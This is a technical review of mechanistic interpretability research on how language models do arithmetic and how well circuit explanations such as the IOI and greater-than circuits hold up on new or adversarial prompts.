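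But 81% of the shapes seemed to come from a related quantity. In multiplication, for example, the last digit of the answer took its shape from the product of the two last digits. Each test case was one quantity at one layer of one model, with the data prepared in one way. Only 46 of the 1,330 cases passed all four tests. On addition, removing a shape lowered accuracy by an average of 15 percentage points in GPT-J but only 2 in Llama.

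### How one neuron can fit both accounts

Suppose a neuron's activation is cos(2π(a − 6)/10), where a is the first number. The activation is 1 when a ends in 6, 0.81 when it ends in 5 or 7, and lower for every other digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe this neuron as reading the period-10 circle. Nikankin and colleagues would take the prompts with the highest activations, find that the first number ends in 6 in all of them, and give the neuron a perfect score as a heuristic for numbers ending in 6. Their procedure uses only the ranking of the prompts, so it can't distinguish a smooth wave from an on-off rule.

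Conversely, any pattern that repeats every ten numbers is a sum of waves that fit a whole number of times into ten, including those with periods 10, 5 and 2. A neuron that fires only for numbers ending in 6 will therefore show strong Fourier components. Even the neuron for results between 150 and 180 could be combining a period-100 wave that peaks at 165 with the straight-line component, which would exclude other peaks such as 65 and 265.

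The toy network that He and colleagues studied spread one algorithm over all its neurons, so a large number of neurons isn't evidence against a single algorithm. The two accounts differ more clearly in how the neurons' outputs combine. A bag of heuristics is an unordered collection of rules that happen to agree on the right answer. If the model adds angles, the neurons with a given period should together produce a point on that period's circle, at the angle of the sum.

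### Adding months in base 10

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found neurons that combine in this second way. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and similar questions about weekdays and hours. The model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February, although it represents months on a circle and so might have been expected to add modulo 12, as a toy network trained on that task would.

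The main evidence comes from patching between the tasks. Feucht and colleagues trained a search procedure to find the few directions that carry the result of each task, then copied the activity in those directions from a month question into an ordinary addition. In more than 60% of cases, the model gave the predicted sum, such as 14, or that number plus 100, and it never gave a month. The extra 100 would be expected if the patch carried the circles but little information about the number's overall size. The reverse patch also worked, though only about 40% of the time for some tasks. Some of the model's mistakes on month questions seem to occur when it converts the sum to a month, since patching from questions it got wrong produced the correct sum 63% of the time.

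The addition happens mainly in the MLP block of layer 18, where 28 neurons (0.2% of the block) do most of the computation. Silencing them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while silencing all the block's other neurons reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron's activation repeats with its group's period, and the neuron writes to a plane in the residual stream with that same period. When Feucht and colleagues summed the outputs of a group for "four hours after 18:00", the result pointed towards the angle for 22.

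Each of these neurons could still be described as a heuristic on its own. One is active when both inputs are even, and another when one input is even and the other is odd. Silencing only these two neurons on month questions moved probability from the correct month to neighbouring months. As a group, however, the neurons have a structure, so "many unrelated rules" is an incomplete description of them.

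Llama's MLP neurons can also do the multiplication that the trigonometric identities require. Each neuron computes two values from the residual stream and multiplies them. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one value varied with the month, weekday or hour and the other with the number to add. In ordinary addition, however, both values varied with both inputs in every neuron. Feucht and colleagues do not derive the exact formula, and they studied only one model.

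Their result may be compatible with the small effect that Kumar and colleagues measured in Llama. Kumar and colleagues tested layers 4, 8, 16, 24 and 28, but not layer 18, and removed at most five directions at a time. The sum in Llama occupies six planes, so removing one shape could leave most of the others intact.

Other evidence also places the addition in the middle layers. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, trained linear classifiers on each layer of the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B. The classifiers could recognise the form of the sum (such as a + a or a + b) by about layer 14, and both the carries and the total by about layer 19. The separate digits of the answer became fully readable only in the later layers. The correct answer first became the top-ranked token between layers 23 and 31.

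Yan interprets this sequence as evidence of structured computation, but it doesn't show that the model adds column by column as people do. The carries became readable at about the same time as the total, not before it. A classifier can also recover a carry from a representation of the numbers even if the model never uses that carry. Kumar and colleagues found no case in which a carry had a shape of its own.

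### Why different models learn the same periods

The addition network's frequencies vary between training runs. The modulus 113 is prime, so no frequency has an advantage over another. Language models instead consistently develop waves with periods 2, 5 and 10. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports these waves in the number embeddings of many transformers, in other kinds of language model and in simple word embeddings from the 2010s. The same periods appear in a plain list of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

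A Fourier spike, meaning a strong wave at one period, is weak evidence that a model can use remainders. Fu and colleagues prove that a spike is necessary for a linear classifier to recover a remainder, but not sufficient. Suppose a model places the even numbers 0, 2, 4 and 6 at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, and the odd numbers 1, 3, 5 and 7 at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4. The odd numbers are further along on average, which produces a spike at period 2. But 1 and 2 share a position, so no cut-off can separate odd from even.

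They then trained models with about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens, changing one thing at a time. All the models in the table had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. The score measures how well a linear classifier could read a number's last digit from its embedding, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Model and training text | Score for the last digit |
| --- | --- |
| Transformer, ordinary text | 85 |
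| Transformer, at most one number per sequence | 45 |
| Transformer, context of two tokens | 41 |
| Transformer, numbers swapped between texts | 29 |
| Transformer, every number replaced at random, with the same overall frequencies | about 0 |
| LSTM (an older kind of network), ordinary text | about 0 |

Whether a network learns usable remainders thus depends on which words and numbers occur together and on the kind of network. The LSTM also learned them when given residual connections, which let each layer add to a running sum as in a transformer. Accuracy on remainders for 3, 7 and 9 stayed near chance throughout.

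Transformers of the same size trained only on addition learned these representations only in some conditions. When the numbers had up to nine digits, split into tokens of three digits, every network learned remainders for 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. With this split, each output token is a sum modulo 1,000, so the task contains modular addition. When each number was a single token, the results depended on the random starting weights and the training method, and accuracy on remainders stayed near chance. In base 15, the networks learned remainders for 3, 5 and 15, but in base 16 they learned none reliably. The periods found in language models therefore follow from decimal notation and from how the training data presents numbers, and don't require scale.

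Accurate addition doesn't require wave-like embeddings. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, trained a wave-based classifier to identify a number from its embedding. The classifier was almost perfect for most of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models they tested. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, which got only 0.05% of additions wrong even though its embeddings show little of the wave pattern. The model might still construct waves in later layers, which this test did not examine.

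Poorly formed embeddings seem to cause some errors. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3, the classifier misclassified only the numbers 0, 4, 977 and 999. Adjusting their embeddings to fit the wave pattern reduced the error rate on additions involving these numbers from 17.6% to 13.0%.

### Mistakes in addition and multiplication

If a model tracks size and remainders separately, it should sometimes get one right and the other wrong. GPT-J's addition errors fit this prediction. Its wrong answers were exactly 10 too small in 46% of cases and exactly 10 too large in 28%, which means the last digit was usually right. The model's final logits rise and fall with a period of 10, which makes the numbers 10 above and below the correct answer the strongest alternatives to it. Failure to carry doesn't seem to explain the errors, since Kantamneni and Tegmark found that answers 10 too small were no more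 common when the last digits required a carry.

Long additions go wrong in another way. Bolton and colleagues describe a model from *The Shape of Addition* (2026) in which a network estimates the carry into a column as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. For the hundreds column of 256 + 147, the quantity is 9/10 + 13/100 = 1.03, so the carry is 1. A small error could push it below 1 and change the answer from 403 to 303. In Qwen3-8B and a Gemma 3 model, errors clustered where this quantity was close to a whole number. The same pattern appeared in a small transformer trained only on addition, before it had finished learning, so it isn't specific to pretrained models.

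Multiplication errors did not follow this pattern when Bolton and colleagues tested five small models on 16,991 products. In Qwen3.5-2B, wrong answers differed from the right ones by 1.1% on average. When the model got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit differed from the right one by an even number 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% expected by chance. In the leading columns of the longest products, however, most wrong digits were off by one.

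The model may therefore track a digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself. That would fit either a period-2 wave or a set of heuristics for odd and even numbers, and Bolton and colleagues examined only the answers, not the activations. The effect was much weaker in two other Qwen models, at 68% and 70%, and absent in the Llama and Gemma models.

Neither account explains multiplication as well as it explains addition. The helix recovers only about two thirds of the real activation's effect when GPT-J multiplies by 1.5. The circuit that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B needs 20 attention heads for multiplication instead of 6, and its faithfulness is 0.90, the lowest of the four operations.

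## Circuits whose stated algorithm fails on new prompts

Wang and colleagues proposed that GPT-2 small solves the indirect object identification (IOI) task by dropping any name that occurs twice and outputting the one that remains. On their prompts, the model nearly always gives the answer this algorithm predicts. But simpler rules predict the same answers, because in all 15 templates the right name occurs once, the wrong name occurs twice, and the wrong name is also the last one mentioned. The rules predict different answers only when the names occur in other patterns.

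| Order of names in the prompt | Drop repeated names | Avoid the most frequent name | Avoid the most recent name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mary, John, John (original task) | Mary | Mary | Mary |
| Mary, John, John, John | Mary | Mary | Mary |
| Mary, John, Mary, John | no answer | tie | Mary |
| Mary, John, Mary, Mary, John | no answer | John | Mary |

A high faithfulness score doesn't help to choose between these rules, because it compares the circuit with the model and not with any rule.

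Average scores can also hide failures on the original prompts. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) checked whether circuits choose the same name as the model on each prompt. Under mean ablation, the circuit that Wang and colleagues found matched 99.5% of GPT-2 small's right answers but only 15.2% of its wrong ones. These mismatches barely lower the average because the model is rarely wrong. One test set had 225 errors in 26,000 prompts, so a circuit that reproduced none of the errors could still agree with the model 99.1% of the time.

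When the circuit doesn't reproduce one of the model's errors, it has picked the right name, so it must lack whatever causes the error. Restoring 63 omitted combinations of head and position raised the share of reproduced errors from 14% to 75%. The model's errors tend to be close calls, on which any imperfect circuit might disagree with the model. But on IOI, Zhang and colleagues found that the circuit still matched the model less often on errors than on right answers that were equally close.

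### Repeating both names

Wang and colleagues tested the third pattern in the table themselves by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one. The model's logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and it ranked John above Mary on 23.4% of prompts instead of 0.7%. Inserting a sentence about John had no such effect, so repeating Mary's name caused the change, not the extra text. They did not test the circuit on these prompts.

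Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested both. Their doubled-name prompts insert "Mary was happy" between "When John and Mary went to the store" and "John gave a drink to". The tripled-name prompts also insert "Mary sat on a bench". The table gives average logit differences in favour of Mary over 200 prompts of each kind.

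| Prompt | Whole model | Circuit | Circuit as a share of the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| Mary doubled | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| Mary tripled | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The stated algorithm should discard both names on the doubled prompts, yet Nainani and colleagues report that GPT-2 small still favours Mary about 89% of the time. They probably calculated that figure from the average logit difference rather than by counting right answers. A difference of 2.12 means odds of about 8 to 1, or 89% if only the two names are considered. Doubling the name lowered performance less here than in the earlier test, perhaps because the inserted sentences were different.

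For the tripled prompts, Nainani and colleagues expected the algorithm to output John, since Mary is now the most repeated name. Strictly, that prediction follows from the rule about frequency, and the algorithm as stated again gives no answer. The model prefers Mary on average, so neither rule describes its choice. A rule of avoiding the most recent name would give Mary every time, but it doesn't explain why the preference for Mary weakens with each repetition. Repeating a name evidently makes GPT-2 small less inclined to choose it, as the stated algorithm requires, but something else makes the model favour Mary.

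The circuit did better on these prompts than the model it was supposed to explain, although it should have failed on them if it carried out the stated algorithm. On the tripled prompts, it did slightly better than on the original ones.

### The ablation gives away the answer

This happens because of how researchers isolate a circuit. The IOI circuit includes each head only at particular positions, and the duplicate-token heads only at the second "John". Mean ablation replaces those heads' output at every other position with its average over sentences in which no name repeats. This has little effect on the original prompts, because no other name repeats there.

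On a doubled prompt, the full model's duplicate-token heads also respond to the second "Mary", which leads some later heads to suppress Mary. The ablation removes this misleading signal but keeps the one about John. The S-inhibition heads then receive only the signal about John, and the name movers copy Mary. The researchers' choice of which position to keep therefore determines which repeated name the circuit suppresses.

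Nainani and colleagues call this S2 Hacking, after S2, their label for the second mention of the subject. They traced it through the heads' attention. In the full model, one S-inhibition head (L8H6) attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the isolated circuit, it attends more than twice as much to that "John" as to that "Mary". One duplicate-token head and two induction heads shift in the same direction.

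They then restored the connections through which the second "Mary" reaches the duplicate-token and previous-token heads, which made the circuit worse at the task but more faithful to the model. Adding ten connections to the original 110 lowered the circuit's logit difference on doubled prompts to 1.62, or 77% of the model's. Adding twenty more lowered it to 0.97 on tripled prompts, or 79%.

A fresh search for important heads on the new prompts found the same ones as before, so the refitted circuits contain exactly the original 26. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That is fair as a claim about components, but the algorithm still gives no reason to prefer Mary. The other three S-inhibition heads attend more to John even in the full model, which helps explain the model's preference but leaves open why they do so. The model also does better when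 Mary comes first, and one previous-token head (L2H2) mostly attends to whichever name came first. How these effects combine to produce the final choice remains unexplained.

Shared components are also weaker evidence of a shared algorithm than they seem, because a component can be necessary for one task by being necessary for almost every task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits of heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in five models. With one of their two extraction methods, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit, and with the other method the gap was 5.4 points. Much of the overlap between circuits came from MLP blocks, which the IOI circuit leaves out, so the problem may be less serious for IOI.

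### Searching for the worst prompts

The doubled-name prompts came from reasoning about the algorithm. Another approach is to test a circuit on many ordinary prompts and examine the ones where it does worst. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) did this for the IOI circuit and two others, the docstring circuit and the greater-than circuit. The docstring circuit, in a four-layer transformer without MLPs, names the next undescribed parameter in a Python function's documentation. The greater-than circuit, in GPT-2 small, completes a span of years.

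They ran each circuit on a million pairs of prompts, one to be completed and one to supply the replacement activations. For each pair, they measured the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's output distributions. If the model is certain of one token, a divergence of 2.3 means the circuit gives that token a probability of about 10%. "Matched" pairs meet the constraints of the circuits' original tests (for example, the two IOI prompts share a place and an object), while "any" pairs don't have to.

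| Circuit | Replacement prompt | Average | 99th percentile | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IOI | any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| IOI | matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The unmatched results are hard to interpret because the ablation inserts so much material from the replacement prompt. On the worst IOI pair, "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", the model predicts "Tiffany" and the circuit predicts "them", with "Daniel", a name from the replacement prompt, as its third choice. On seven of the ten worst docstring pairs, the replacement prompt is the same function, which has a parameter called "file". The circuit usually answers "file" on these pairs, although the original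 function has no such parameter. These cases show that components outside the circuit can override it, which may reflect the replacement more than the explanation. KL divergence also covers the whole vocabulary, while Wang and colleagues set out to explain only a choice between two names.

The matched failures are more damaging. In one, Alicia and Steven have fun at a hospital, and the prompt ends with "Steven gave a kiss to". The model predicts "Alicia", but the circuit strongly prefers "Steven", and neither name appears in the replacement prompt. This is a standard IOI sentence, which the circuit is supposed to explain. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that romantic objects such as a kiss or a necklace activate components outside the circuit, because the circuit did especially badly on prompts with those objects in the unmatched test, but they did not identify any such components.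 The template may also matter, because in all ten of the worst-scoring matched IOI prompts they list, the two people "had a lot of fun".

Faithfulness on a single prompt can reach tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) show in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that such extreme scores often come from dividing by a model preference close to zero. If the model's preference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, faithfulness is 2,100%, although the two differ by only 0.2. The KL divergence and wrong-name comparisons above don't have this problem.

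The greater-than circuit did much better. Even on its ten worst unmatched pairs, its top answer was the same as the model's. But every test prompt used the template that researchers had used to find the circuit, so the result supports the choice of components without showing whether "greater than" is the right description of what they compute.

### Comparing numbers or recalling years

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The score for this prompt is the total probability of two-digit endings above 32 minus the total for 32 and below. The model's average score was 81.7%. In the circuit they found, attention heads bring the start year to the last position, and the last four MLP blocks raise the logits of later years. When the circuit received the original start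 year and the rest of the model received one ending in 01, the average score was still 72.7%.

GPT-2 might represent 32 as a quantity and favour larger numbers, or it might have learned which endings tend to follow each start year. The task has only 97 possible start years, so a lookup table could produce the same answers as a numerical comparison.

The vectors entering GPT-2's MLP blocks lie in order of year, as one would expect if the model compared years as quantities, but the model doesn't seem to depend much on this order. Removing the directions that show it hardly changed performance, and removing all linearly readable information about the year from the heads' output lowered the score only to 64.7%.

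Other evidence is also consistent with GPT-2 using learned associations. It gives less probability to end years more than 15 to 20 years after the start, probably because wars and dynasties have typical lengths, whereas a comparison alone would not distinguish between later years. No single neuron separates later years from earlier ones. In one MLP block, each of the ten most important neurons raises or lowers the probability of particular end years, and their summed effects approximate "greater than", much as heuristic neurons combine in arithmetic.

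Hanna and colleagues then changed the prompts. Every example in the table uses 32, and the last column gives the share of the model's performance that the original circuit recovers.

| Prompt | GPT-2's answer | Original circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17 | larger numbers | 98.8% |
| The price of that gem ranges from $1732 to $17 | larger numbers | 88.9% |
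| 1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17 | larger numbers | 67.8% |
| The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17 | larger numbers (wrong) | over 90% |
| The war lasted from the year 732 BC to the year 7 | larger numbers (wrong) | over 90% |
| 1732 is smaller than 17 | 32 (wrong) | not used |

On the number list, adding one more MLP block and two heads raised the circuit's share to 90.3%, so the circuit does more than complete one template. But it also runs when the answer should be smaller, and it doesn't run on the one prompt with an explicit request for a comparison. GPT-2 may choose larger numbers almost by default, since it mostly continues even short random lists of years with later years.

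The wrong answers help show when the circuit runs, but they don't settle how it works. Even a circuit that compared quantities perfectly would give later years if the word "year" and a number were enough to activate it. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism between memorisation and general mathematics, which seems right on this evidence. Researchers could test this further by comparing start years that are common in the training text with rare ones. Learned associations should be less reliable for rare years, whereas a comparison of quantities should work about equally well for both if the model represents both clearly.

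### Scoring the model, the circuit and the algorithm separately

These cases suggest a test for any circuit said to implement an algorithm. Researchers write down the stated algorithm and its simplest alternatives, including the conditions under which each is supposed to apply. They then build prompts on which these algorithms give different answers. For each prompt, they record the answers of the model, the isolated circuit and the stated algorithm, the last of which they can work out by hand.

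| Result on the deciding prompts | Likely reason |
| --- | --- |
| Only the algorithm differs | The components are right but the description is wrong |
| Only the circuit differs | The circuit lacks components, or the ablation disrupts it |
| Only the model differs | The description fits the isolated circuit but not the model |
| All three agree | The algorithm has survived a test that its rivals failed |

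On the doubled-name prompts, the algorithm gives no answer, the model predicts Mary, and the circuit predicts Mary too confidently. The description is therefore wrong, and the circuit is incomplete. Measuring only the circuit's accuracy would have hidden both problems, because the circuit appears to solve the new task easily.

When scoring a circuit, researchers should compare its individual answers with the model's, including the model's mistakes, and repeat the test with another kind of ablation in case the first one reveals the answer. They should also keep only the connections that belong to the circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

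Finding a different circuit on new prompts doesn't prove that the model uses a different algorithm. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits had different connections, but those found with one kind of token generally worked on the others. To check that their method could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. In these models, the method found circuits with different functions.

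Researchers can run the modular addition network on all 12,769 inputs, so they do not need to search for inputs on which candidate algorithms give different answers. Even the full set of outputs would not identify the network's algorithm, because networks that use the Clock and Pizza algorithms can give the same answers. Testing a language model on prompts where candidate algorithms disagree can likewise rule out a wrong algorithm, but confirming the right one still requires evidence from inside the model.

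### Correct within a declared range

A circuit could still be a correct explanation for a limited range of prompts. Wang and colleagues studied sentences with two names, one of them repeated, and said they did not fully understand what happens when both repeat. On this view, prompts that repeat both names show the explanation's limits rather than an error in it.

That reply is enough when the researchers define the range by a property anyone can check without running the circuit, such as the number of names, and the circuit matches the model throughout that range. For IOI, it explains the failures on doubled-name prompts but not the kiss for Alicia or the errors that Zhang and colleagues collected, because those all come from standard IOI sentences. It also doesn't justify calling the mechanism a general algorithm, since several rules give the same outputs within the range.

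Some circuits do work on new prompts. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes one for grammatical agreement that carries over to other templates, natural sentences and words not used to find it. Transplanting its activations from one template to another also worked, except from the simplest template to the others.

Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. They found that different templates engage different circuits for IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) studies such differences between individual IOI prompts. The definition is useful only if researchers can tell in advance which prompts belong together. Otherwise, any prompt on which a circuit fails can be counted as a different task. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that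 there is not yet a principled way to group prompts in advance.

A declared range is also not enough to control a model or guarantee its behaviour, because users will write prompts outside it. On those prompts, the model may even fall back on a rule it no longer normally uses. In one example, Wu and colleagues took a circuit that favoured plural verbs in one sentence and used it to push the model towards plural verbs in another, but the model favoured singular verbs instead.

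## Mechanisms that change with the prompt

The addition network receives every problem in the same form, but a language model receives the same task in many wordings and languages and may solve it in more than one way. The usual method for finding circuits can't detect this because it averages each connection's score across prompts and keeps the highest-ranked connections.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) showed in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that that average can be misleading. They ran the search on an even mixture of two unrelated tasks, adding numbers and recalling which object is in which box. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the resulting circuit's faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as high as that of the circuits found for each task separately (0.92 and 0.60). The separate circuits did poorly on each other's tasks,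 with the addition circuit scoring −0.17 on boxes and the box circuit 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit was essentially these two combined, and only 2% of its connections belonged to neither. A faithful circuit for one task could therefore also be a mixture of several mechanisms.

### A separate circuit for each prompt

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* introduces ACC++, a method that traces a circuit for each prompt instead of averaging across prompts. It starts from the components that directly affect the answer's logit and works backwards to find what made each attention head attend where it did.

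A standard decomposition of a head's query-key matrix, W_QK, turns its attention score xᵀ W_QK y into a sum over channels:

σ₁(x·u₁)(y·v₁) + σ₂(x·u₂)(y·v₂) + …

Here x and y are the residual stream at the current and earlier positions, uₖ and vₖ are fixed directions, and σₖ is the strength of channel k. Since x and y are sums of earlier components' outputs, each term splits further into contributions from individual components. A signal is one component's output along one channel. ACC++ subtracts signals from the calculation, starting with those estimated to matter most, until the head's attention to the earlier position falls below a threshold. It treats the subtracted signals as the cause of the attention, then repeats the process for the heads that produced them. The whole trace uses activations saved from a single run of the model.

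The researchers applied this to the IOI task, using 3,000 prompts with 15 wordings. The correct name came first in the opening clause in half of the prompts and second in the rest. They kept the prompts that each model answered correctly and grouped circuits that shared many signals. GPT-2 small's circuits formed two clear groups, one for each name order, with no clear subgroups for wording. Pythia-160M's circuits grouped mainly by wording. In Gemma 2 2B, neither name order nor wording separated the circuits cleanly.

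The table compares a typical circuit from each of GPT-2 small's two groups, showing some of the signals that lead the name-mover head L9H9 to the right name.

| | Right name first | Right name second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to | Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to |
| Answer | Justin | Kelly |
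| Signal in both | "proper noun" | "proper noun" |
| Signal that differs | general cues, such as "structural or sequence-completing token" | "second item in a parallel pair" |

In the Kelly prompt, four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in the pair, and the S-inhibition head L8H6 writes a matching signal at "to". L9H9 then attends from "to" to "Kelly". This signal can't pick out "Justin" because that name comes first. Overall, the signals that L9H9 receives at "to" in the two prompts point in partly opposite directions.

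The researchers interpret this as two mechanisms for finding the name, but one mechanism could produce the same difference. Wang and colleagues found that S-inhibition heads mainly pass on the position of the repeated name, which depends on the order of the names. A signal for avoiding the first name should differ from a signal for avoiding the second, just as the addition network's activations differ between 3 + 4 and 5 + 6 even though it uses the same algorithm for both. The labels in the table are some evidence for two mechanisms, because the Justin circuit has no equivalent "first item" signal. But a language model wrote those labels, and only 63% of the GPT-2 signals tested had a label that fit their strongest examples reliably better than random text. ACC++ also doesn't trace what causes an MLP block to write a signal, so part of each mechanism is missing.

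The researchers then translated IOI prompts into Spanish, French and Portuguese and tested mGPT, a multilingual model. Most of the same heads and MLP blocks were active in all four languages, but the signals between them often differed. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, with a correlation of 0.88 between circuit distance and a measure of family relatedness. The researchers call this result suggestive because four languages provide only six pairs. Gemma's circuits also grouped by language, but not by the order of the names.

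### How much of a circuit recurs

Li and Subramani also measured how much circuits vary between prompts for the same task. They defined each prompt's circuit as the 10% of units with the highest importance scores, and the task's circuit as the units that appear in at least half of the prompts' circuits. They then calculated how much of each prompt's circuit the task's circuit covered. The median across tasks and models was 88.6% when the units were attention heads and MLP blocks, but only 3.9% when they were single MLP neurons.

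Both numbers should be interpreted with care. Gemma 2 2B has a total of 234 attention heads and MLP blocks, so each prompt's circuit contains about 23 of them. In the two Gemma models, more than 93% of the units in the task circuits were MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, so its circuits for different prompts were almost certain to overlap.

Two prompts may share more than 3.9% of their neurons, because the 3.9% figure includes only neurons selected for at least 50% of prompts. Suppose every prompt uses a random 10% of the model's neurons, always drawn from the same quarter of them. Each neuron in that quarter is then selected for 40% of prompts, so the measure is zero, although any two prompts share about 40% of their neurons.

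The heuristic account of arithmetic also predicts some variation between neurons. A neuron that is active for results between 150 and 180 should matter for 226 − 68 but not for 90 − 20, even if both problems use the same overall method. The neurons that recur seem important. Ablating a task's own neuron circuit lowered accuracy on that task by 29.4 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did.

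The search method can affect which circuit is found more than the task does. Li and Subramani used two methods that calculate importance in similar ways, but the circuits of heads and MLP blocks that the two methods produced for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23. Overlap here is the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Circuits that one of these methods produced for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

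A difference between the circuits found for two sets of prompts is not enough to show that the mechanism varies. At a minimum, researchers have to use the same method and the same units for both sets, and check how much the circuits differ when they repeat the search on prompts of the same kind. Even a difference larger than that variation may not affect what the circuits compute.

### Different circuits that do the same work

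Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from Pythia models for a single copying task while varying how common the tokens were, which tests whether the mechanism changes with the prompt when the task stays the same. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, so the model should continue with the target. They used four frequency bands and a mixed condition, in models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and ran the circuit search three times for each combination of model and condition.

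Circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands, but only by 0.013 to 0.032. Repeating the search within one band changed the circuits much more. In the largest model, circuits from the same band had an average overlap of 0.39. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. Their search removes any connection whose removal barely changes the output, so if a model has several routes to the same answer, small differences between prompts can determine which one the search keeps.

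The transfer test starts with the core, the connections found in all five conditions. It adds the extra connections found for one band and measures how much accuracy rises on that band and on the others. If those connections perform a computation specific to their band, they should help much less on the others. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

| Pythia model | Gain on the same band | Gain on other conditions | Ratio |
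| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70M | 12.2 | 9.9 | 81% |
| 160M | 30.4 | 28.2 | 93% |
| 410M | 45.0 | 43.4 | 96% |
| 1B | 51.3 | 48.5 | 94% |
| 1.4B | 75.6 | 73.3 | 97% |

Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by no more than 3 points. The extra connections therefore contributed to accuracy, and most of their contribution was not specific to one band.

The ratios may overstate this somewhat. The gains on the same band match the whole accuracy gap between the core and a full circuit, but Bayat Makou and colleagues also report that connections found in only one band add almost nothing. The extra connections in this test therefore probably included many shared by several bands, which would make a high ratio easier to reach. The result also depends on the type of ablation. The table uses resample ablation. With mean ablation, the ratio was between 66% and 96%, and the advantage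 on the same band was not statistically significant.

Whole circuits transferred better from rarer words to common ones than the reverse. In the 1.4B model, circuits found with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, while circuits found with common words were 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The circuits for rarer words were larger and contained many of the connections in the circuits for common words. "Interchangeable" therefore describes the extra connections fairly, but some complete circuits less well.

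In a test that did not rely on the circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the residual stream at the last position with the one from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted activity at least 94% of the time, and swaps between prompts in the same band gave almost the same result. This shows that the bands share a format for the result. It is weaker evidence that they share the earlier computation, because the swap worked best in late layers, where the answer may already be present.

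Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested subject-verb agreement. The ratio there was 94% to 99%, and only one of the five models had a reliable advantage on the same band. The ratio was about −6% in the small transformers trained to switch rules on a cue, where the computations do differ.

They acknowledge that the study covers one model family, two tasks and one way of varying the prompts, and that it could have missed advantages smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points. The search also makes one decision about each connection for all token positions, so it can't tell whether two bands use the connection at different positions. It records which components are connected but not what passes between them, so it would miss a difference like the one at L9H9.

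Word frequency had one clear effect on the models. Predictions settled later for rare words, typically 78% to 90% of the way through the layers, compared with 61% to 72% for common ones. The same computation can evidently take more layers on some prompts than on others.

### When circuits fail to transfer

Changing the structure of a prompt has larger effects than changing how common its words are. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks by altering their grammar, complexity or subject matter. They tested whether a circuit found on one variant was about as faithful on a second variant as the circuit found on that second variant. The table gives the number of pairs of variants across three models.

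| Task | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | No transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Copying a sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Copying transferred every time, which agrees with the results for Pythia. The evidence for different mechanisms is strongest for IOI and the box task, but complete failures were rare even there.

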